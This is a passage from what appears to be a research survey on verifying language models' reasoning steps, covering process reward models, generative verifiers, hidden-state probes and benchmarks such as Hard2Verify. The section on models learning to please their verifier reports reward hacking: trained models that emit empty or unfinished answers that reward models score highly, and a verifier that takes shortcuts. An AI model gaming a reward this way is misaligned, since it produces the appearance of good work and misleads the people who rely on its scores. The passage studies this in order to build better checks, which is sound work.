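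Those comparisons weren't controlled, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. So the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced human annotators and labelled the same sets of solutions in different ways. Training on step labels again worked better than training on outcome labels. Outcome labels from the large model, which could penalize a right answer reached by bad reasoning, worked better than a simple check of the final answer, so part of the usual disadvantage of outcome supervision comes from rewarding such answers.

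The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more labels and harder problems, and they measured only how well a reward model picks correct answers. Both studies suggest that final answers alone are a poor guide to whether the steps are right, but neither shows that a verifier must learn from step labels to be useful.

### Whether step labels are needed in theory

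Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes needn't require vastly more data than learning from steps. They consider a learner who has n solutions, each of H steps, with only a total reward for each. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting the average total reward of a new model is then at most a constant times

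H^(3/2) · √(C·log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage, and is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new model takes a step to how often the model that produced the data took it. If solutions become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many of them to keep the bound the same. This increase is large, but it is slower than the exponential growth researchers had feared given how quickly the number of possible solutions grows with their length.

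The result holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, and the data cover the steps that the new model will take. If the new model often takes a step that never appeared in the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem addresses only how much data is enough, so a practical training method may still do worse with outcomes than with steps.

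The more important limit for a verifier is that the theorem covers only the total reward across the steps. If the label records only whether the insurance payment was right, a reward model can predict the totals exactly by giving zero reward to every step except the last. Those step rewards contain no information about whether clause 4 or clause 6 applies. Jia and colleagues give developers good reason to doubt that they need step labels to train a model that gets right answers, but their result doesn't show that a deployer who needs the steps themselves to be right can do without such labels.

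Jia and colleagues also examine using completions as step rewards. They prove that the ideal reward is a step's advantage, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success, and that using the chance itself can lead to a worse model. If 6 of 8 completions succeed after a step, the step was good if the chance before it was 50% and bad if it was 90%. Citing the storm clause doesn't change the chance of a correct payment, so its advantage is zero and this measure doesn't detect the mistake either.

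### Verifiers that write out their analysis

A generative verifier writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. In an example from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a solution had to find 0 raised to an enormous positive power. It cited the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and answered 1. A small Qwen model, asked to check the solution, wrote that the rule was true but that 0 was the base in this problem, not the exponent, and rejected the step. A reviewer can read that explanation and agree or disagree with it, which isn't possible with a bare score of 0.2.

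Earlier generative verifiers, such as ThinkPRM and GenPRM, learned from analyses that larger models wrote and developers filtered using human labels or sampled completions. Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, needs only outcome labels. The verifier reads a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The verifier produces several such responses for each solution, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Training therefore reinforces careful checking of steps if it leads to better predictions.

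Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 for finding the first error from 60.3 to 85.2. The gain depended on having the model write an analysis. In a comparison on a related model, F1 rose by 13.9 points with an analysis and by 0.7 without one. Older methods that learn scores from outcomes and write no analysis reached 41.5 and 45.3 on a similar model, even with 197,000 labelled solutions. Responses with an analysis were about 38 times as long, so they required more computation.

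Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work:

I(Z;Y|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D|Y,R)

The left side is how much information the written analysis Z contains about the correctness of the steps, Y, beyond what the model represents before it starts writing, R. On the right, H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the analysis, H(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate, and H(D|Y,R) is the uncertainty about D that remains once the correctness of every step is known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit), the verifier is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain once the correctness of the steps is known. The analysis must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the correctness of the steps beyond what is in R.

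In mathematics the last term is small, because sound steps nearly always give a right answer, but in other work it can be large enough to make the guarantee meaningless. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where agents use tools, between 2.5 and 5.4 points on average, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. They suggest that agents often fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, which no single visible step reveals.

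Outcome rewards can also produce a verifier that takes shortcuts. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, it kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right, but its labels for steps improved only briefly and then got worse. A developer who tracked only outcome accuracy would have missed this decline. The researchers recommend starting from a model that already reasons well step by step, and stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the responses get shorter.

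Gadetsky and colleagues' method, uPRM, uses no labels. It inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then measures the probability an existing language model assigns to those signs. This is the earlier formula for the position of the first error, with the language model's own probabilities in place of trained scores. The method judges about 13 solutions together, so that each gives the model context for the others. It then trains a reward model to predict the most plausible positions.

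The resulting F1 averaged 48 across four sets of problems, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately and 56.5 for the Qwen team's model trained on human labels. The researchers also had to correct a flaw in the joint judgment. It could score very well by putting the error at the same position in every solution, wherever the errors really were, so agreement among a model's own judgments isn't evidence that they are true.

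The simplest generative verifier is a strong general model with a prompt, and it has become hard to beat. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, neither of them now a leading model, had no training for the task but found errors slightly better than the Qwen team's trained 72-billion-parameter verifier. The training in TIPS made a small model much better at locating faulty steps, at least in mathematics, but little better at choosing answers. Its best verifier picked a right answer from eight candidates 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model with only a prompt. A deployer who only needs to select answers may therefore gain little by training a verifier.

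### When a model learns to please its verifier

A verifier's mistakes matter more when a system searches for answers that the verifier scores highly, even if the model writing the answers isn't trained on those scores. Wang and colleagues had a model write up to 128 solutions to each problem and used a trained verifier to pick one. With several of their verifiers, accuracy began to fall as the number of solutions grew. They attribute this to a few wrong solutions in the larger pool that the verifier scored higher than the right ones.

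A system that retries after every rejection gives wrong answers more chances to pass the verifier. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and a model that can't solve the problem gets five independent attempts, the chance that a wrong answer passes is 83%. The true figure would often be lower because real attempts resemble each other, but feedback that explains each rejection could raise it. A catch rate measured on single answers therefore overstates how well the verifier works when the system can retry.

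Training puts much more pressure on a reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues used reward models to train three Qwen models on mathematics problems for up to 532 rounds. With a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels, one Qwen model collapsed within 50 rounds and another after several hundred. The collapsed models produced empty or nearly empty responses, which the reward model scored at about 0.65.

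With uPRM as the reward, two of the three models finished training without collapsing, and one of them reached 82.9% on a standard test, compared with 80.1% when only right answers were rewarded. The third began to exploit the reward after about 100 rounds by leaving answers unfinished. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that the equation leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The step is correct, and the reward model scored it 0.99. Other unfinished answers scored between 0.94 and 0.99. As with the insurance claim that never mentions exclusions, a verifier that judges only the written steps does not penalize what is missing.

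None of the remedies tried so far is dependable:

- The experiments used a training method called PURE, which values a solution by roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum, so a model can't gain by adding easy steps. Its developers say this delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it.
- Gadetsky and colleagues mixed in a reward for truly right answers on 10% of the problems. This did not reliably help, and in one case the collapse came earlier.
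- Changing the labels changed the form of the exploitation. When they trained a reward model on uPRM's labels in the ordinary supervised way, the empty responses disappeared, but the model began to put its whole solution into a single long step.

A fixed rule that rejects any response without a final answer would stop both the empty responses and the unfinished ones. It would not stop the single long step, which contains an answer. Rewards that compare each step with an answer key or a chess engine are harder to exploit, but they exist only where such a standard does. (Training on a verifier's judgments can also make written reasoning less informative, as the section on reasoning records explained.)

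### Errors that the verifier shares

A model that misreads the storm clause as covering burst pipes may well repeat the mistake when asked to check its own work. A second model trained on similar text could make it too. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Prompted self-checking and methods like uPRM, which learn from a model's own judgments, are the most vulnerable to these errors.

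Direct measurements of shared errors are scarce. In the closest large study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked each other's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the models writing the answers got stronger, verifiers caught a much smaller share of their errors. The verifier's own ability to solve problems helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It mattered little on easy problems, and on the hardest it helped only above a certain threshold. In some cases, including when the model writing the answers was strong, GPT-4o as a verifier improved the results no more than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

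These findings don't prove that the models share blind spots, since a strong model's remaining errors may be too subtle for any checker to catch. Either way, a catch rate measured on a weak model's mistakes will probably be too high for a stronger model's, so a deployer that upgrades the model doing the work should retest its verifier, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

The obvious remedy is a verifier from a different family of models. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work that found checking across families particularly effective. Some evidence also suggests that verifiers don't just inherit the weaknesses of the model whose solutions they learned from. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier trained on one model's solutions could judge those of a more capable model, and uPRM, which is built on a Qwen model, helped pick better answers from Llama models. Evidence that doesn't come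 from a language model, such as a filed figure or the text of the policy, is even more independent.

A second verifier adds less the more its misses overlap with the first's. Suppose two verifiers each catch 70 of 100 faulty answers. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9. If the second misses 80% of the faulty answers the first missed, together they miss 24, so the second catches only 6 more. In either case, the second also adds false alarms. If each verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, the two together could flag nearly 10%. A deployer can measure the overlap by running both verifiers on answers with known errors and counting how many both accept.

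## Checking steps from the model's internal activations

Rules, reward models and critics all check what a model wrote or did. The sentence "no exclusion applies" looks the same whether or not the model compared the exclusions with the damage report. But the computation that produced the sentence may differ, and whoever runs the model can record that computation. As a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The list that a layer passes on is the token's hidden state at that layer. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studies hidden states because of doubts about whether written reasoning reflects a model's inner computation.

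Such a check can also take little compute, because the hidden states already exist once the model has written its solution, whereas a process reward model has to read the whole solution again. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) scores solutions from hidden states using a network with about 2 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and compares it with a process reward model that has 7 billion.

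### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

The most detailed method so far is Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Edinburgh. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, compare it to inspecting a program's execution trace to find out why the program failed. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, in four stages:

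1. **Make the model's parts readable.** Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, whose individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. The researchers trained a substitute for each block, called a transcoder, to give the same output for the same input. A transcoder has 131,072 internal features but lets only the 128 strongest act on any token, so a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as multiplication. The substitutes then replace the original blocks.
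2. **Build a graph for each step.** At the last token of a step, software traces influence backward from the tokens the model is likely to write next. The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Each link records how strongly one node influenced another.
3. **Turn the graph into a list of measurements.** The software keeps the nodes and links that account for most of the influence, for example 80%. Some measurements describe the computation as a whole, such as the number of active features and the model's certainty about the next token. Others describe how strongly features are active and in which layers, or the graph's shape, such as the length of the shortest path from the question to the output.
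4. **Predict whether the step is wrong.** A classifier that combines many small decision trees learns from graphs of steps with known labels.

The tasks were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A larger Llama model labelled the steps. For the two kinds of expression, a program also checked each step, and the researchers kept only the steps where its result matched the model's label. They dropped every step after the first error.

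The table gives results as AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 50. The last column is CRV's false alarm rate when it catches 95% of wrong steps.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best of ten other methods | CRV | CRV's false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 59 | 76 | 79% |
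| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 76 | 92 | 37% |
| School word problems | 6.6% | 63 | 70 | 80% |

CRV beat every other method on every task, but these false alarm rates are far too high for routine use. Among 1,000 steps from word problems, CRV would flag 63 of the 66 wrong ones and about 744 correct ones.

The comparison also leaves out obvious alternatives such as process reward models and critics that read the text. All ten other methods used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. For the expressions, a short program can check the steps almost perfectly. The simple hidden-state classifiers scored only 53 to 56, well below what other researchers have reported for similar classifiers on other tasks. On word problems they worked best on layer 0, which represents the words before the model has done any computation, so they may not have been a strong test of what hidden states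 contain.

The graph's shape mattered least in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, although they describe errors as leaving "structural fingerprints" in the graph. Removing the measurements of shape raised the false alarm rate from 37% to 39%, while removing the measurements of how active and influential the nodes were raised it to 49%.

The error patterns carried over poorly from one task to another, as these AUROC scores show:

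| Classifier trained on | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic expressions | School word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false expressions | 76 | 70 | 44 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 62 | 92 | 57 |
| School word problems | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| All three | 65 | 91 | 71 |

Two of the scores are below 50, so those classifiers did worse than guessing. Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on true-or-false expressions beat the best untrained method on its new task. Training on all three tasks fixed most of the problem, but the score on true-or-false expressions was still 11 points below that of a specialised classifier. An insurer would therefore need labelled errors from its own kind of claims.

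### Repairing a faulty step

Because the graph consists of identifiable features, the researchers could change one and rerun the step. In one case, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first, getting 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

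In another case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

These repairs are good evidence that the features helped cause the errors rather than just accompanying them. However, Zhao and colleagues describe only these two repairs. They don't report a success rate or how often such a change would make a correct step wrong, and a person had to work out which feature to change.

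Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried more general repairs on two Qwen models, with little success. They found a direction in the hidden states that predicted errors, but pushing the model away from it raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending the smaller model's hidden states equally with those from a correct solution lowered its accuracy from 65% to zero. The two papers are compatible, since a signal can reliably predict an error without causing it. Changing one feature whose role is known is also a much smaller intervention than overwriting half of a hidden state.

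### Simpler probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built some of the simplest probes for checking results. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. One of their error detectors uses two probes. One predicts the first digit the model is about to write, and the other predicts the first digit of the correct answer. The detector reports an error if the two predictions differ.

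In the model's later layers, digits lie roughly in a circle, so one version of the probe reduces the hidden state to a point on a plane and converts its angle θ into a digit:

digit = 10 · θ / 360°

An angle of 252 degrees, for example, means 7, the correct first digit of 798.

Most of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time on a test set in which half of the answers were wrong. Probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a different one. Probes trained on plain sums were over 80% accurate on written steps from word problems that need only addition. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong.

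Longer reasoning often contains several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROC was 84 on competition mathematics and 67 on logic puzzles. Stopping the model once a probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being right cut the text generated by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

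The probes trained on mathematics scored only 56 to 63 on the logic puzzles. The probe trained on logic ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were off by 17 to 31 points on average, so a fixed pass mark would have let through the wrong share of answers.

The probe in *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a practical step verifier. It has fewer than 10 million parameters and takes as input the hidden states of every token in a step. Its training data was all mathematics, with labels from DeepSeek-R1 or from the model under test. The scores below compare the probe with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest process reward model overall in these tests. They measure how well each verifier finds wrong steps without raising false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

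| Model that wrote the steps | Subject | Probe | Process reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | Planning and general knowledge | 67 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 63 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B | Planning and general knowledge | 56 | 53 |

The probe ran between 2.6 and 25 times as fast as the leading reward models. Training it took four hours on one GPU. The paper gives the cost of labelling as 200 dollars in one place and more than 2,000 in another. Combining a probe's score with a reward model's gave better results than either alone on all three mathematics datasets, which suggests that the two make only some of the same mistakes.

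In a less encouraging independent comparison, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested ReProbe and three simpler verifiers on mathematics solutions in which experts had marked the first error, if any. The verifiers' F1 scores, which measured how well they found that error and accepted error-free solutions, ranged from 18 to 33, and ReProbe scored 29. Adding measurements of how strongly tokens draw on one another raised ReProbe's score to 35 and increased the model's processing time by about 18%. On the same kind of measure, the Qwen team's reward model trained on human labels scored 56.5. It had far more training data, so the gap doesn't show that hidden states contain less information than text.

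Li and Zhu's HSRM reads hidden states, but it averages over the steps and gives each solution a single score, so it doesn't check individual steps. It learns this score from final answers. HSRM matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 settings, but did worse than the 7-billion-parameter reward model on harder mathematics.

### What a probe may have learned

A probe can predict errors well without detecting the errors themselves. Models answer hard questions wrongly more often, so a probe that only detects difficulty will score well on a set that mixes easy and hard questions.

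Yuan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 95 on one 3-billion-parameter model, and results across nine models ranged from 67 to 98 in cross-validation. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The probe's AUROC was already 79 after the first step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors from the start, but its activations may only represent how hard the problem is.

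Comparing solutions to the same problem removes most of this ambiguity. Wrong solutions scored as more suspicious on average, but the difference was slight in a 14-billion-parameter model. When the probe chose among 12 solutions from the 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen answer was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

In other recent tests, too, much of a probe's success came from the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe of hidden states scored 68, the same as a baseline that used only output probabilities and features of the question. But on 73 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair were to the same question, the probe scored 74 and the baseline was close to guessing. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness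 at most about 3 points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

A probe can also learn trivial features such as formatting. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

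For a step verifier, the hardest test is finding the step that ruined a solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, defined that step by sampling completions from many points in each solution. If V(t) is the share of completions from step t that reach the right answer, the best value still reachable is

V*(t) = the largest V(t′) for any t′ ≥ t

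The failing step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final answers predicted whether solutions were correct with an AUROC of 81. A classifier using only surface features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 77. At a threshold of 50%, the probe accepted 81% of the wrong solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through.

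No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. An average of five probes beat the rule in one of two settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the failing step is. The labels were also noisy, because the researchers could sample only a few completions from each point. The failing step, as defined here, may not be the first step with a mistake.

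If the insurer has amended clause 4 of its policy and the model received only the old version, even a perfect reading of the hidden states would not reveal the change. Someone still has to compare the step with the current policy.

### Who can use these checks

Training or running a probe requires access to the model's activations. The provider of a commercial model has this access, but most companies that use the model through the provider don't. Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The paper shows that a developer can run probes at scale, though it isn't about the correctness of reasoning steps.

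A company that hosts an open-weight model can run probes too. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that applies them to live requests. A probe can run alongside the model without slowing it, but it may lose data if it falls behind. It can also run as part of generation, which adds a delay but lets it stop a request before the next token. An insurer that wants to block a payment needs the second option.

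A probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on, as Ni and colleagues point out, so a new model version needs a new probe and a new test. With CRV, a new version also needs new transcoders. The researchers trained theirs on 10 billion tokens with 32 high-end GPUs. CRV also has to build a graph for every step, and the researchers describe it as a scientific instrument, not a verifier for production use.

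CRV's results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in the probe studies had 72 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematics, and none involved settling insurance claims or drafting legal documents. A company with its own open-weight model and a few thousand labelled steps could reasonably try a probe as an extra signal that takes little compute, for example to send more claims to an adjuster. It shouldn't use a good probe score as a reason to skip checks that a claim would otherwise get.

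## Measuring how well a verifier finds errors

A verifier's catch rate is the share of faulty steps that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound steps that it flags. Published tests often merge the two into a single score, which can hide that a verifier misses nearly every faulty step.

### From two rates to one score

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 1% of steps are faulty, a program that passes every step is 99% accurate. Two other scores give faulty and sound steps equal weight. If d is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate, and s = 1 − f is the share of sound steps that the verifier passes, the scores are

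balanced accuracy = (d + s)/2

balanced F1 = 2·d·s/(d + s)

Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so a single low rate pulls it down sharply. Suppose a verifier passes 99% of sound steps and flags only 10% of faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy is 54.5%, slightly better than guessing, but its balanced F1 is 18%.

Some real verifiers come close to this. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 verifiers on solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. When GPT-4.1 judged every step, its balanced accuracy was 56.2% and its balanced F1 was 24.7%. A reader can work back from two such scores, B and F, to the underlying rates, which are

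B ± √(B·(B − F))

For GPT-4.1, this gives rates of 98% and 14%. The 14% must be the catch rate, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark almost every step as correct.

Other verifiers have the opposite fault and reject too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed its task. The programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones, depending on the model. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attack in the test but accepted only 23% of valid solutions, so a deployer who looked only at the attacks would have missed the fault.

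Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". For Pandit and colleagues a correct step is positive, so their "true positive rate" is the share of correct steps that a verifier passes. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the same benchmark with errors as the positive class. A "false positive" is a missed error in the first paper and a false alarm in the second. This choice affects precision, recall and ordinary F1, but not balanced accuracy or balanced F1. When errors are the positive class, recall is the catch rate, precision is the share of flags that are right, and ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Some papers write "F1" when they mean balanced F1, so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

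A verifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate both depend on how readily it flags steps. Barkallah and colleagues ran their verifier up to eight times and flagged a step if any run did. More runs catch more errors but raise more false alarms. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, their method and a plain language-model judge both caught about 90% of the faulty steps in Hard2Verify, but their method raised fewer false alarms, a difference that comparing catch rates alone would not have shown.

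### Four test tasks

Researchers test verifiers on four main tasks: judging every step, finding the first error, judging the whole solution, and picking the best of N solutions. Suppose the model in the insurance example gets the depreciation wrong in step 3 of five, and the verifier flags only step 4. If every step after a mistake counts as faulty, the verifier has caught one of three faulty steps. It has missed the first error but correctly judged the whole solution to be wrong. Whether it would pick the best of several settlements depends on how it scores the others.

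A model's score can depend heavily on the task and the prompt. On Hard2Verify, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 83.3 for whole solutions, 70.9 for individual steps and 45.3 for finding the first error. When Pandit and colleagues instead asked it to label every step and took the first one it marked as wrong, its score for finding the first error rose to 57.8. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

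A verifier can also reach the right verdict on a whole solution for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored verifiers on proofs first by the verdict alone, then by whether the stated reason and location of the error also agreed with experts. The second method lowered the average balanced F1 by 9.0 points and the average catch rate by 12.3 points. With this stricter scoring, gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but caught only 32% of flawed ones.

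A verifier that finds errors well won't necessarily pick correct solutions well. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained two small verifiers in the same way, one on PRM800K's human step labels and the other on proofs whose steps Lean had helped to label. The PRM800K verifier was better at finding first errors on a standard benchmark, with a balanced F1 of 83.0 against 74.9. But when choosing one of 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time, barely more than random selection (32.4%), while the other verifier did so 35.9% of the time.

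The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although human graders marked only 30% as correct. Even if it had accepted every correct proof, only about 38% of the proofs it accepted would have been correct, so choosing among them could not have helped much. The other verifier's lead is also small and comes from only 30 problems.

The best test of a verifier is the one closest to its intended use. If a system only blocks bad payments, its verifier has to judge whole answers correctly, whereas a system that sends a reviewer to a particular step needs a verifier that locates the faulty step.

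### Four public benchmarks

Four benchmarks account for many of the published scores. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a verifier must find the first error in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. *PRMBench* (2025) tests how well a verifier judges individual steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which uses the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models write. Hard2Verify has labels for every step and tests how well a verifier judges steps, finds first errors and judges whole solutions.

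| Benchmark | Problems | Models that wrote the solutions | Errors | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 cases, from school to olympiad mathematics | Weak to medium | Natural | Several human experts mark the first error |
| PRMBench | Over 6,000, mostly easy mathematics | Weak | Injected by a language model | 80,000 step labels, synthetic with human checks |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 cases in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning | Early reasoning models | Natural | People mark the faulty steps |
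| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to 80 olympiad-level problems | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Natural | Experts label every step |

The ratings of model strength for ProcessBench and PRMBench come from Pandit and colleagues. All of the models that wrote these solutions would look weak next to today's models.

ProcessBench has 400 cases from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of three harder sets (*NCV*, 2025). Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found an error in the reasoning in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A single average over the four sets hides how well a verifier performs on the hardest problems, where checking final answers is least reliable.

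In PRMBench, a language model inserted errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. This makes it easy to produce many examples of a chosen kind of error, but the inserted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. The benchmark also tests whether a verifier notices redundant steps, which can be correct, so the separate soundness scores are more relevant to a deployer who cares only about errors.

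The overlap with PRM800K is also a problem because many reward models were trained on that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all such models from its PRMBench results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included theirs, which found fewer first errors than the verifier trained with Lean (43.3% against 47.4%), despite any advantage from the overlap.

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, so a verifier can solve the problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer, without finding the mistake. Pandit and colleagues count only about 10% of ProcessBench problems as open-ended, compared with 78.5% of the samples in Hard2Verify.

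### Hard2Verify and the scores of newer models

To build Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had three leading models of 2025 write step-by-step solutions. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, judged every step with the official solutions at hand, and reviewers checked their work in three rounds. The labelling took over 500 hours. The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

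Verifiers that did well on older benchmarks often failed on this one. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model had a balanced F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 here. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Both scored below 50, which is what a verifier would get if each verdict had an even chance of being right.

In one typical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. The human annotators rejected it because two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical.

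GPT-5 was the best verifier in October 2025, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 for individual steps, 89.5 for whole solutions and 69.7 for first errors. Higher reasoning effort helped most models that had adjustable effort. Moving gpt-oss-120B from low to high effort raised its step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6, but majority voting over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement.

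Results from 2026 are similar. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) retested the step-level task in *Reasoning Jury*, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested verdicts on whole solutions.

| Verifier | Published | Individual steps, balanced F1 | Whole solutions, balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4, original prompt | August 2026 | 85.3 | – |
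| GPT-5.4, new prompt | August 2026 | 83.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new prompt | August 2026 | 73.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new prompt | August 2026 | 69.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | – | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | – | 85.5 |

The tests used different prompts, so the scores don't show that models have stopped improving at finding errors, let alone that Gemini has become 14 points worse. The new prompt in the Reasoning Jury tests asks for specific defects with evidence and tells the model to leave out vague ones, which probably discourages doubtful flags. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 82% of its flags but caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used another prompt. The quality of the labels may also be limiting the newer models' scores.

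The same study found that several cheap judgements can replace an expensive one. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b that discussed their findings scored 82.3, about 13 points above the best single run, at roughly a sixth of the cost of Opus 4.6. A majority vote across different models did much worse than discussion because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step, so most errors didn't get enough votes.

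### When errors are rare

In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are faulty. In ordinary use the share may be closer to 1%, which greatly changes what a flag means. If b is the base rate, the share of steps that are faulty, then the share of flags that are right is

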